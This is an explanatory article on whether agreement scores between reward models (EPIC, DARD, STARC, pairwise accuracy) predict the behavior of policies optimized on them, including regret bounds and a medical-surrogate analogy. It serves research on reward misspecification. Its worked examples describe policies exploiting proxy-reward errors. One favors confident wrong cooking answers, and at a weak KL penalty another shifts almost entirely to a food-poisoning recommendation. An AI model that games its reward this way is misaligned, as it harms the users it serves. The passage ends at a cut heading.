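# When agreement between reward models predicts agreement in optimized behavior

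## What is being predicted, and from what?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. The program makes an attempt, a rule called the *reward function* gives the attempt a number, and training adjusts the program so that high-scoring attempts become more frequent. The *policy* is the program viewed as a rule for choosing actions or outputs. For a game or a robot simulation, an engineer can often write the reward function by hand. Nobody can write down a rule for most of what people want from a language model, so developers learn one from data, usually from people's comparisons of outputs. This learned reward function is called a *reward model*.

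Training a policy on a reward model takes a lot of computing, so developers like to check the reward model first by measuring how closely it agrees with a reference they trust. An *agreement score* is any number, available before training, that measures how closely two reward functions agree. But developers need to know how the policy will behave after training, and a high score does not guarantee that it will behave well. Since the 1980s, medical statisticians have worked on the similar problem of deciding when a quick measurement can stand in for the outcome that matters to patients.

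### Rewards, policies and training

Suppose a company wants an assistant that answers cooking questions. A reward function that measured exactly how much each answer helps the cook would be the *true reward*. The company has no such function, and having an expert test every answer in a kitchen would be far too slow. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard workaround, which has the same name and is abbreviated RLHF. Developers start with a language model already trained on large amounts of text and train it further on good answers written by people. Next they show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to many such choices. Finally they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

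The fitting step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a formula that turns scores into probabilities of preference. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). This is about 73% if the first answer leads by one point and about 95% if it leads by three. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two reward models can therefore give very different scores and still encode the same preferences. This is one reason researchers have built *reward distances*, measures of agreement that ignore differences that cannot change behavior.

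Once training begins, the reward model becomes a *proxy reward*, the reward that training optimizes in place of the true one. Developers commonly optimize it in two ways. Reinforcement learning, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the policy. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy stays the same, but the assistant drafts n answers, the reward model scores them, and the cook sees only the one with the highest score.

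Both methods shift the assistant's answers away from those of the *base policy*, the policy before training. *KL divergence* measures the size of this shift. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become, and it is zero if nothing has changed. Best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most n times likelier, because an answer must be among the n drafts to be chosen. Its KL divergence is therefore at most log n, or about 2.8 for sixteen drafts.

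Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, so developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 survey, notes that without this penalty language models often learn to output nonsense. With the penalty, the ideal solution gives each answer a new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ is the weight of the penalty. A smaller τ lets the policy move further, which means greater *optimization strength*.

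*Regret* is the true reward that a developer loses by optimizing the proxy reward instead of the true one. To compute it, one would optimize a policy for each reward, score both policies by the true reward, and subtract. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) also includes the KL penalty in each policy's score, while other work compares the true reward alone.

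### Why not train a policy and look?

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and introduces a reward distance named EPIC as an alternative.

The most obvious reason to want an alternative is that PPO takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues explain that this is because the policy must keep generating new outputs while training updates it. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports PPO runs that each used 32 Nvidia H800 processors for about 48 hours, or roughly 1,500 processor-hours per policy. At that rate, a developer choosing among twenty reward models would need about 30,000 processor-hours, and more if she repeated runs to average out random variation.

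Gleave and colleagues timed methods of comparing reward functions on a toy task in which a point slides along a line toward a target. For 25 comparisons, a rough version of EPIC took 17 seconds and PPO training took over four hours. The time saved depends on the distance measure and the precision required. The full version of EPIC took nearly two hours, and another distance measure took more than eight hours, longer than PPO training.

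The rollout method can also mislead. It produces a false negative when the reward function matches what the user wants but the training algorithm fails to optimize it. An observer who sees only the resulting poor policy blames the reward. A false positive is harder to spot. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a reward model that has learned to rank A first, then C, then B. While A is available, the policy chooses it and looks perfect. If A becomes unavailable after deployment, the same policy chooses C, the user's least favorite.

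The cooking assistant can fail in this way. Suppose a cook asks what can replace buttermilk. Answer A names a substitute with the right amounts, B names it without amounts, and C is detailed, confident and wrong. The people who compared answers sometimes mistook detail for quality, so the reward model ranks A first, C second and B third. On this question, best-of-n sampling selects A whenever A is among the drafts, and nobody notices that the reward model ranks C above B.

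On a question about a rarer ingredient, the base policy never writes A. It writes B 90% of the time and C 10% of the time. If B is worth 6 points of true reward and C is worth nothing, answers average 5.4 points without selection. With four drafts, the reward model picks C whenever it appears, which is 34% of the time, and the average falls to 3.9. With sixteen drafts, it picks C 81% of the time and the average falls to 1.1. Selecting by the true reward would average almost exactly 6 points in both cases, so regret rises from about 2 to about 5 as optimization gets stronger.

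Computing an agreement score could have revealed this error without any training. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, and this model gets two out of three. A reward model that ranks B above A above C gets the same score. Unlike the first model, it incurs regret on the buttermilk question, where it picks B although A is available, and none on the rarer ingredient, where only B and C are available. Which model does more harm depends on the answers the policy can reach, so pairwise accuracy over the three answers cannot distinguish them.

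*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes a related objection to ranking accuracy, the main metric for reward models in RLHF, and to other common metrics. They all treat any departure from the true reward as harmful, although different errors affect training in different ways. Ranking accuracy is popular partly because it requires only people's preference labels, not access to the true reward.

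The two errors of the rollout method also bear on what an agreement score should predict. A false negative is a mistake about the reward function, but if the developer is going to use the same training algorithm anyway, users will get the poor policy, and a useful prediction would have included it. A false positive concerns behavior in a setting that the test left out. Any claim that a score predicts behavior therefore has to name both the optimization method and the setting. The method alone can change how useful a score is. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found its accuracy scores a good guide to best-of-n sampling but insufficient for choosing a reward model for PPO.

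### The agreement score as a surrogate

In osteoporosis trials, the outcome that matters, or *true endpoint*, is whether patients break bones, which takes years to observe. Researchers can instead measure bone mineral density as a *surrogate*, a stand-in for the true endpoint. The US drug regulator formally accepted this surrogate in December 2025, according to IFP, a think tank. ISPOR's *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* reports that about 60% of new US drugs over twenty years were approved on the basis of surrogates, and that most surrogates lack strong evidence that they predict real benefit.

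Several researchers have described AI evaluation as a surrogacy problem. The Surrogate Science Project (on GitHub) applies the term "surrogate" to language models that grade outputs in place of people, and to a model's written reasoning when evaluators treat it as a record of its internal computation. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, treat the grades from these "LLM judges" as surrogates for outcomes that are expensive to measure, and check the grades against a small sample of those outcomes for each policy. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) applies ideas about surrogate outcomes to medical benchmarks. A 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, argues that correlation between a surrogate and its target does not show that improving one will keep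 improving the other as optimization pressure grows.

Most of this work concerns scores given to the outputs of a system that already exists. An agreement score comes earlier, before there is a trained policy to examine. The correspondence with medicine then looks like this:

| In a clinical trial | Osteoporosis example | In reward modeling |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A drug | The reward model chosen for training |
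| Trial | A study of that drug | One training run, or a set of runs |
| True endpoint | Fractures | The trained policy's behavior |
| Surrogate | Bone mineral density | The agreement score |

The last row fits least well. Doctors measure bone density in patients after the drug has had time to act. An agreement score is a property of the treatment and is measured beforehand, so in that respect it is more like a laboratory test of the drug. Bone density also varies between patients in the same trial, so a statistician can check whether those with denser bones have fewer fractures. No such comparison is possible within a training run, because all of a policy's outputs share the agreement score of the reward model behind it.

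Training also doesn't change behavior by changing the agreement score, whereas a drug may prevent fractures by changing bone density. Ideas about how an effect passes through the surrogate inside each patient therefore apply poorly here, though ideas about whole trials apply better. Each reward model has one agreement score and one training result, so a researcher can test whether the two rise and fall together across reward models. The analogy is still slightly off, because a trial compares treated patients with a control group, and the base policy has no agreement score to serve as the control. The natural comparison is therefore between reward models.

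### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Asking whether a reward model "tracks" true value can mean two things. It can mean asking whether the proxy reward rises and falls with the true reward across outputs, so that the assistant's higher-scoring answers help the cook more. Statisticians call the medical version, measured across patients within a trial, *individual-level association*. It can also mean asking whether agreement scores rise and fall with results across reward models, so that assistants trained on reward models with higher agreement scores help cooks more. The medical counterpart is *trial-level association*, which compares effects across trials.

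Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, makes the same distinction for companies that use automated tests to decide whether to release a change to an AI product. Each change corresponds to a trial. Even if an automated judge agrees with people about which customer-support replies are good, the company still does not know whether changes that raise the judge's score will also raise the share of customers whose problem stays solved. Schultzberg proves that the patient-level and trial-level properties are logically independent. The treatment may act on the outcome only through the surrogate in every trial, yet effects on the surrogate may not predict effects on the outcome across trials, for example if the same gain in bone density gives a different amount of protection under each drug. Conversely, the two effects may match perfectly in every trial even though the treatment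 reaches the outcome by a separate route.

In real data, the link across trials can be very weak. Schultzberg had a language model rate how clearly the headlines in 183 experiments from the news site Upworthy told readers what they would get. Both the ratings and the click rates were fairly precise, yet changes in the rating accounted for only about 2% of the variation in changes in clicks. A weak link is not very surprising, since clarity and clicks are different goals, but more precise ratings would not have made it strong.

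The confusion is especially tempting with reward models because many agreement scores summarize output-by-output tracking. Pairwise accuracy, for example, condenses thousands of comparisons between answers into a single figure for one reward model. The comparisons make that figure precise, but they provide no evidence about whether reward models with higher figures produce better policies. For that question, each reward model counts as one observation, and only after someone has trained a policy on it. One score paired with one result is not enough to distinguish a stable relationship from the peculiarities of a single case, as Schultzberg notes of product changes.

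## How is the distance between two reward functions computed?

A useful distance between two reward functions must ignore exactly those changes to a reward function that make no difference to behavior. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why it isn't enough to score many examples with both functions and average the absolute differences. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 makes the differences enormous, yet the same policies still earn the most. The differences can also be tiny when two reward functions favor opposite behavior, as when one gives 0.001 points for each correct answer and the other takes 0.001 points away.

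### Changes that leave behavior alone

Most work on reward distances concerns tasks with many steps, such as steering a robot across a room. At each step the robot is in a *state* s, takes an action a and ends up in a state s′. The reward function assigns this step a number, R(s, a, s′). A policy's value is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less.

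*Positive scaling*, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number, leaves the order of policies unchanged. So does *potential shaping*, which gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Engineers use shaping to speed up learning, for example by giving a robot partial credit for getting closer to its goal. Shaping preserves the order of policies because the amount added when the robot enters a state is subtracted when it leaves. After T steps, the discounted additions sum to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term shrinks to zero as T grows, and the second depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not choose.

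*Redistribution over next states* matters when an action has an uncertain result. If pressing a button leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, a reward of 4 for one room and 0 for the other averages the same as 2 for each. Redistribution also allows any change to the reward for a step that can never happen.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this list is complete. In a given environment, two reward functions put all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. This is a stricter test than having the same best policy, because two reward functions can share a best policy and still rank all the others differently, including the imperfect ones that training tends to produce.

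Scaling matters more for language models trained with a KL penalty, because multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as cutting the penalty's weight to a tenth. A distance that ignores scale therefore does not reflect differences in optimization strength. Developers can handle this separately by putting all reward models on a common scale before training.

### EPIC step by step

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, removes the effects of shaping and scaling and then measures what is left. Gleave and colleagues begin by converting each reward function to a *canonical form*, a standard version shared by all reward functions that differ only by shaping:

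C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E stands for an average over an action A and two states S and S′, all drawn independently at random. The formula starts with the reward for the step, subtracts the average reward for steps that start in s, adds γ times the average reward for steps that start in s′, and subtracts a constant. If shaping has lowered the reward for every step out of s, it has also lowered the average for those steps, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The term for s′ works the same way.

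Next, EPIC computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a *coverage distribution*. The user chooses this distribution, which sets the steps to compare and how often each occurs. The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and stays the same if either reward changes scale. The distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Uncorrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, so a distance of 0.7 doesn't indicate partial similarity.

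A world with two states, X and Y, is small enough to work through by hand. Let the agent move to either state or stay put at every step, let γ be ½, and give all states and moves equal weight. The "trip" reward pays 4 for moving from X to Y and nothing else. Shaping it with potentials Φ(X) = 0 and Φ(Y) = −8 produces a "disguised" reward that pays nothing for that move:

| Move | Trip reward | Disguised reward | Canonical form of both |
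|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| X to Y | 4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Y to X | 0 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Y to Y | 0 | 4 | −0.5 |

The move from X to Y earns 4 under the trip reward. Moves that start in X average 2, moves that start in Y average 0, and all moves average 1, so the canonical value of this move is 4 + ½ × 0 − 2 − ½ × 1 = 1.5. Under the disguised reward, the move earns 0 and the three averages are 0, 6 and 3, so its canonical value is also 1.5 (0 + ½ × 6 − 0 − ½ × 3).

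The raw columns have a correlation of −0.52, which would put the two rewards 0.87 apart, close to opposite. But their EPIC distance is 0, and the best plan under both is to alternate between X and Y. A third reward that gives 4 only for staying in Y leads to different behavior, and its EPIC distance from the other two is 0.75.

Gleave and colleagues give similar examples on a three-by-three grid. Their "Sparse" and "Dense" rewards look different, but Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse, so the distance between them is 0. Their "Path" and "Cliff" rewards are 0.27 apart, although they have the same best policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour along the top row. The detour loses 1 point but avoids the risk of a fall, which would lose 4. Someone who trained policies on the non-slippery grid could wrongly conclude that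 Path and Cliff were equivalent.

EPIC detects the difference because it does not depend on how the environment responds to actions. For the same reason, it also counts differences that may never matter. A developer who knows that the floor will never be slippery may not care about the distance of 0.27. That distance corresponds to a fairly high correlation, 0.85. Because of the square root, even a correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

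In larger tasks, EPIC has to estimate its averages from samples, and each sampled step needs its own set of comparison steps. The full version that Gleave and colleagues timed used 32,768 sampled steps with 32,768 comparison steps for each, or more than a billion reward evaluations. The 17-second version used 4,096 of each, or about 17 million evaluations.

The choice of coverage distribution can matter more than the number of samples. Gleave and colleagues tested this with a maze reward called "Mirage", which equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on steps from an agent that moved at random, and 0.00005 on steps from an expert, who had no reason to go near the spot. The distance was large, at 0.40, only on a mixture of random and expert movement. Gleave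 and colleagues recommend covering all plausible steps broadly, though a sample still can't reveal errors in places it doesn't include.

### Using knowledge of the environment

EPIC averages over random pairs of states, and in many of those pairs an agent can't move from the first state to the second in one step. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a ten-by-ten grid, which has at least 10,000 combinations of starting and ending cell. An agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 distinct moves.

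A hand-written reward function can usually score an impossible step sensibly. A learned one has never encountered such a step, and its score may be arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, keeps EPIC's overall recipe but draws next states from a model of what can actually follow. The canonical form becomes:

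C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is one that could follow s′. The last term still pairs S′ with S″. A step from S′ to S″ may not be possible, but the two states are at least close to each other.

Wulfe and colleagues tested EPIC and DARD in a simulation where an agent has to avoid bouncing balls. One reward function matched a shaped version of the true reward on every possible step and returned random noise on impossible ones. Its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD and 0.64 under EPIC, which is close to the EPIC distance between unrelated reward functions. For a learned reward model, the distances were 0.03 under DARD and 0.69 under EPIC. When the researchers trained another model on the kind of mismatched steps that EPIC uses, its EPIC distance was only 0.01, which is good evidence that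 the impossible steps had caused the large EPIC distance.

DARD needs a model of the environment and assumes that the environment will stay the same after deployment. It also works poorly where neighboring steps all earn nearly the same reward, as when a robot moves in tiny increments, because noise in the reward model is then larger than the real differences. Skalse and colleagues add that impossible steps can still affect the last term of the formula, so two reward functions that rank every policy identically may have a DARD distance above 0.

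STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances computed in three steps. The user first canonicalizes each reward function with a formula that removes both shaping and redistribution. The user then normalizes each result by dividing it by a measure of its size, which removes differences in scale, and finally measures the distance between the two normalized results. EPIC has the same three steps, as Skalse and colleagues show, but its canonical form removes only shaping.

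Their main example of a canonical form is *value-adjusted levelling*:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

To use it, one picks any fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. V(s) is the expected total reward from following this policy starting in s, and the average is over the states that action a can lead to. The result is how much better it is to take action a in state s than to follow the fixed policy. Averaging over next states removes redistribution. Shaping does not affect the result because it lowers V(s) by Φ(s), which offsets the change in the reward.

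In the two-state world, with a random policy, V(X) is 3 and V(Y) is 1 under the trip reward. For the move from X to Y, the formula gives 4 + ½ × 1 − 3 = 1.5, and the other moves also match the table. EPIC and value-adjusted levelling agree here because the agent can reach every state from anywhere with certainty. They can differ over the button that leads to one of two rooms. Value-adjusted levelling treats "4 or 0" and "2 either way" as the same, while EPIC can distinguish them. This distinction is useful if the odds might change after deployment, because the two rewards would then give the button different values.

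Researchers disagree about whether STARC is practical. Skalse and colleagues say it takes little computation, since anyone who can run reinforcement learning in an environment can also estimate V there. Nyanhongo and colleagues reply that estimating V takes many rounds of computation, which comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid.

The estimates can also be far off. Skalse and colleagues compared rewards for a simulated robot arm, using a version of STARC that runs from 0 to 2. The distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with an added false target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The order is right, but the values mean little, probably because the method adds up absolute values, so random errors accumulate instead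 of canceling.

### Pairwise accuracy

Developers of language models mostly use pairwise accuracy instead, comparing two answers to the same prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that the difference between the two answers' scores has the same sign as the difference in their true rewards, for pairs drawn from a chosen distribution. For several prompts, pairwise accuracy is the average of this probability over the prompts.

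Since only the sign counts, pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the margins. Return to the cook who needs a substitute for buttermilk. Answer B is still worth 6 points and C nothing, and suppose that A is worth 10. Two reward models both rank A first, C second and B third:

| | True reward | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Answer B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer C | 0 | 1 | 9 |
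| Pairwise accuracy | | 67% | 67% |
| Correlation with true reward | | 0.75 | −0.02 |
| Distance, √((1 − ρ)/2) | | 0.36 | 0.72 |

Both models have the same pairwise accuracy, although by the correlation one is a fair guide to the true reward and the other is useless. Whether this difference matters depends on the optimization method. Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking, so it would choose the same answers with either model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also uses the margins. With a penalty weight of 1, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of A relative to C by about 8,100 under Model 1, but by only 2.7 under Model 2. Razin and colleagues prove that when the margins are too small across all answers, even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow.

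The score also depends on which outputs the developer compares. Both models score 100% on the pairs A–B and A–C but 0% on B–C. Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark answers may differ substantially from those the policy writes during training, which can make the measured accuracy misleading. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) sorted the answers to each prompt by true reward and drew the better and worse answer in each test pair from selected ranks. The choice of ranks affected how well accuracy predicted the results of training.

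Pairwise accuracy is closely related to Kendall's rank correlation within a prompt, which is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. For both models in the table, this correlation is (2 − 1)/3, or one third. If there are no ties and every pair counts equally, pairwise accuracy is (1 + Kendall's correlation)/2, which is two thirds for both models. An accuracy of 50% therefore means a correlation of zero.

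EPIC becomes a within-prompt correlation too if one treats the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. Nothing follows the answer, so the canonical form subtracts the average score for that prompt. This suits reward models trained on comparisons, because people compare answers to the same prompt, and their choices can't be used to tell whether one prompt should have higher scores overall than another. For a single prompt, the last row of the table is the EPIC distance. Across many prompts, EPIC differs from pairwise accuracy because it allows only one scale for all of them. If a reward model exaggerates its margins on some prompts, its EPIC distance from the true reward increases, while its pairwise accuracy stays the same.

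### Recent uses with language models

Although this conversion is simple, there appear to be no published applications of EPIC, DARD or STARC to reward models that score text answers, even in 2025 and 2026. The closest recent work, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), applies EPIC to reward functions that a language model writes as code for simulated robot tasks. On one set of ten manipulation tasks, three methods of generating the code produced rewards about 0.2 from the reference reward and a fourth about 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. The comparison used only steps from a competent policy, so it could have missed an error like the one in the Mirage reward.

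In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that score how well a camera image matches a written description of the goal. They adjusted them to reflect regularities of the task, such as the fact that a pole leaning left is as far from upright as one leaning equally far right. The models' EPIC distance from the true reward fell from 0.43 to 0.28 for balancing a pole, but only from 0.34 to 0.31 for reaching with a robot arm.

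The most likely reason for the gap is a lack of suitable data. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances like EPIC when a dataset contains true rewards, but datasets of human preferences usually record only which answer people chose. Experiments like those of Wen and colleagues avoid this problem because a second reward model stands in for the true reward and can score every answer.

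## What do the regret theorems guarantee?

A regret theorem uses the distance between a proxy reward function and the true one to bound regret, the true reward that a developer loses by optimizing the proxy. The bound's usefulness depends on how small the distance must be to rule out any level of regret, and on whether anyone can measure that distance on the behavior that training will produce.

### EPIC's bound

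For tasks with finitely many states and actions, Gleave and colleagues proved that

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

Regret here compares a policy that is optimal for the true reward with one that is optimal for the proxy. D is the EPIC distance between the two rewards. ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, measured as its root mean square over the coverage distribution, and is at most 1 if every reward lies between −1 and 1. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the total weight of all present and future steps, which is 20 when γ is 0.95.

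K measures how well the coverage distribution covers the steps that the two optimal policies take. If one of them takes a certain step with probability 30% at some moment, and that step makes up 1% of the coverage distribution, K must be at least 30. K must be large enough for every step, every moment and both policies. If the coverage distribution leaves out a step that either policy takes, no K is large enough and there is no bound. This happens when the Mirage reward is checked on an expert's steps, because a policy that optimizes Mirage heads for the spot that the expert never visits.

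The proof uses little more than the definition of K. Let e be the average absolute difference between the two rewards on the coverage distribution. On the steps that an optimal policy takes, the average difference is at most K times larger. Added up over time, the policy's value under one reward is therefore within E = Ke/(1 − γ) of its value under the other. Now compare the two policies:

- The proxy-optimal policy's true value is at least its proxy value minus E.
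- Its proxy value is at least as high as that of the truly optimal policy, because it is the best policy for the proxy.
- The truly optimal policy's proxy value is at least its true value minus E.

So the proxy-optimal policy loses at most 2E of true reward. The 16 in the theorem is this 2 multiplied by two factors from the EPIC formula. One is another 2, because EPIC halves the difference between the normalized rewards. The other is 4, because putting a reward in canonical form can make it up to four times larger.

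Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1. Every policy's return is then between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so regret cannot exceed 2/(1 − γ), however bad the proxy is. The theorem gives a tighter bound only if 16KD is below 2, or equivalently, if D is below 1/(8K).

With uniform coverage, K is at most the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. A small task with 32 states and 4 actions has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 combinations. If K is 4,096, the distance must be below 1/32,768, or about 0.00003, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.999999998. K can easily be this large. If the task always starts in the same state and an optimal policy's first step has only one possible outcome, that step has probability 1 under the policy and 1/4,096 under uniform coverage, so K is 4,096.

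Better coverage can greatly reduce K. If half of the coverage distribution came from each optimal policy, and each policy took the same mix of steps at all times, K would be at most 2. A distance below 0.06 would then be informative, though a distance that small requires a correlation above 0.99. But a developer would need to know both policies to build this distribution. Finding one requires the true reward, and finding the other requires the training run that the distance was meant to replace. Gleave and colleagues advise covering all plausible steps broadly, a compromise that makes an infinite K less likely but usually leaves K large.

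For continuous tasks, such as controlling a robot arm, the regret guarantee requires an extra assumption. An optimal policy may follow a single path that has zero probability under the coverage distribution, and the two rewards could differ enormously on that path without affecting the distance. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that rewards change only gradually between neighboring steps. This assumption is hard to verify for a neural network.

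### Soundness and completeness

A small EPIC distance can limit regret, but a large one does not imply that regret is high. Suppose the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, and the reward depends only on the state. All policies then earn the same expected reward, so regret is zero however different the two reward functions are. Any distance that ignores the environment has this problem. STARC distances take the environment into account, which allowed Skalse and colleagues to prove both upper and lower bounds on regret.

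Their definitions concern any two policies where the second has at least as high a proxy value as the first. To someone who sees only the proxy, switching from the first to the second looks like an improvement, or at least no loss. The *range* is the true value of the best policy minus that of the worst, which is the largest difference in true value that the choice of policy can make.

- A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that the true value lost in any such move is at most U × range × d.
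- A distance d is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two reward functions, some such move loses at least L × range × d.

Every STARC distance is both sound and complete. Soundness means that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and completeness means that when the distance is large, some change that looks like an improvement would do serious harm. The soundness result also covers policies that are not optimal.

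These results have a geometric explanation. One can describe a policy by how often it takes each step, and its value is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that step. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of frequencies, and optimization moves the policy in that direction. If two rewards point in nearly the same direction, moving the policy along one also moves it along the other. A STARC distance is, up to constant factors, the angle between the two directions after removing the parts that no policy can affect.

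Skalse and colleagues also proved that any two distances that are both sound and complete are within constant factors of each other. They conclude that we should not expect to improve substantially on STARC. This is true of the form of the guarantee, but the constants matter in practice. The soundness theorem shows that U exists without giving its value, and U may be different in every environment. A developer who measures a STARC distance of 0.1 therefore cannot conclude that regret is below 10% of the range, or even below 100%. Two distances within constant factors of each other can also rank the same reward models differently.

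EPIC is not sound in this sense, although it has a bound of its own. Suppose an agent pulls a left or a right lever at each step, and a fair coin then decides whether it lands in a red room or a blue room. The true reward is 100 for the red room and −100 for the blue room, plus 1 for pulling the left lever. The proxy is the same except that the extra point is for the right lever. The coin toss accounts for nearly all the variation in both rewards, so their correlation is 0.99995 and their EPIC distance is 0.005. But the best policy for the proxy always pulls the right lever, which is the worst policy under the true reward. If the room rewards were 10,000 and −10,000, the distance would fall to 0.00005, but the best policy for the proxy would still be the worst under the true reward.

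EPIC's bound holds in this example because it is proportional to ‖R‖, the size of the true reward, instead of the range. As the room rewards grow, ‖R‖ grows as fast as the distance shrinks, so the bound never falls below the actual loss. STARC averages out the coin toss and assigns the two rewards the maximum distance. Skalse and colleagues argue that the range is the right scale because a loss matters relative to what was at stake. Their argument is convincing as long as the levers can never influence the coin.

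### Low error on the data

The developer of a learned reward model usually has a more basic measurement, the model's average error on a sample of data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) shows that whether low average error guarantees low regret depends on which quantity one fixes first.

For a fixed data distribution that gives every possible step some probability, a low enough error guarantees low regret. This follows from the proof of EPIC's bound, which shows that regret is at most 2K/(1 − γ) times the average error, where K is finite if the data cover every possible step. But Fluri and colleagues prove that, for a fixed error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can achieve that error and still produce a policy with high regret.

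A counting argument makes the second result plausible. Suppose a question has 1,000 different harmful answers. Their shares of the data add up to at most 100%, so at least one makes up no more than 0.1%. A reward model could give that answer the top score and be exact on everything else. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, its average error is at most 2 × 0.001 = 0.002, but a policy that fully optimizes it gives the harmful answer every time.

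With a million harmful answers, the same construction works at an average error of 0.000002. There are far more than a million possible harmful texts, so they cannot each make up a substantial share of any dataset. However, the argument shows only that such a reward model is compatible with the measured error, not that training on human comparisons is likely to produce one.

Some guarantees avoid the coverage problem by using the largest error instead of the average. If no answer's score is off by more than e, a policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer gets a true reward within 2e of the best possible. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) bounds regret this way, using the largest error among the candidate answers to a prompt. But the largest error can't be determined from a sample of answers, because an answer outside the sample may have a larger one.

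### What a KL penalty repairs

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when developers regularize training, as they do with the KL penalty in RLHF. Suppose a user asks the cooking assistant how to preserve vegetables. The reward model gives every ordinary answer its true reward, and these rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One answer in a million from the base policy recommends a method that causes food poisoning. Its true reward is −20, but the reward model gives it 20.

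By the usual measures, this reward model is superb. On the base policy's answers, its average error is 0.00004 and its correlation with the true reward is 0.999. A developer who checks 10,000 sampled answers has a 99% chance of missing the dangerous one and finding perfect agreement. The results of ideal training depend on the weight of the KL penalty:

| Penalty weight τ | Dangerous answers after training | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
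|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.014% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.9% | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 99.7% | 19.9 | −19.9 |

The policy collapses at a weight of 1 because switching almost entirely to the dangerous answer raises the proxy reward by about 20 points but adds only about 14 points of KL penalty. The penalty grows with the logarithm of how much likelier an answer has become, so the reward gain exceeds the penalty even if the answer becomes a million times likelier.

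A strong enough penalty prevents the disaster, but the necessary strength depends on the size and rarity of an error that the developer hasn't seen, and a stronger penalty also reduces the legitimate gains. Best-of-n sampling is safer in this example because it can make an answer at most n times as likely. With sixteen drafts, K is at most 16 on the base policy's own answers, so regret is at most 2 × 16 × 0.00004, or about 0.001 points.

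### Guarantees relative to the base policy

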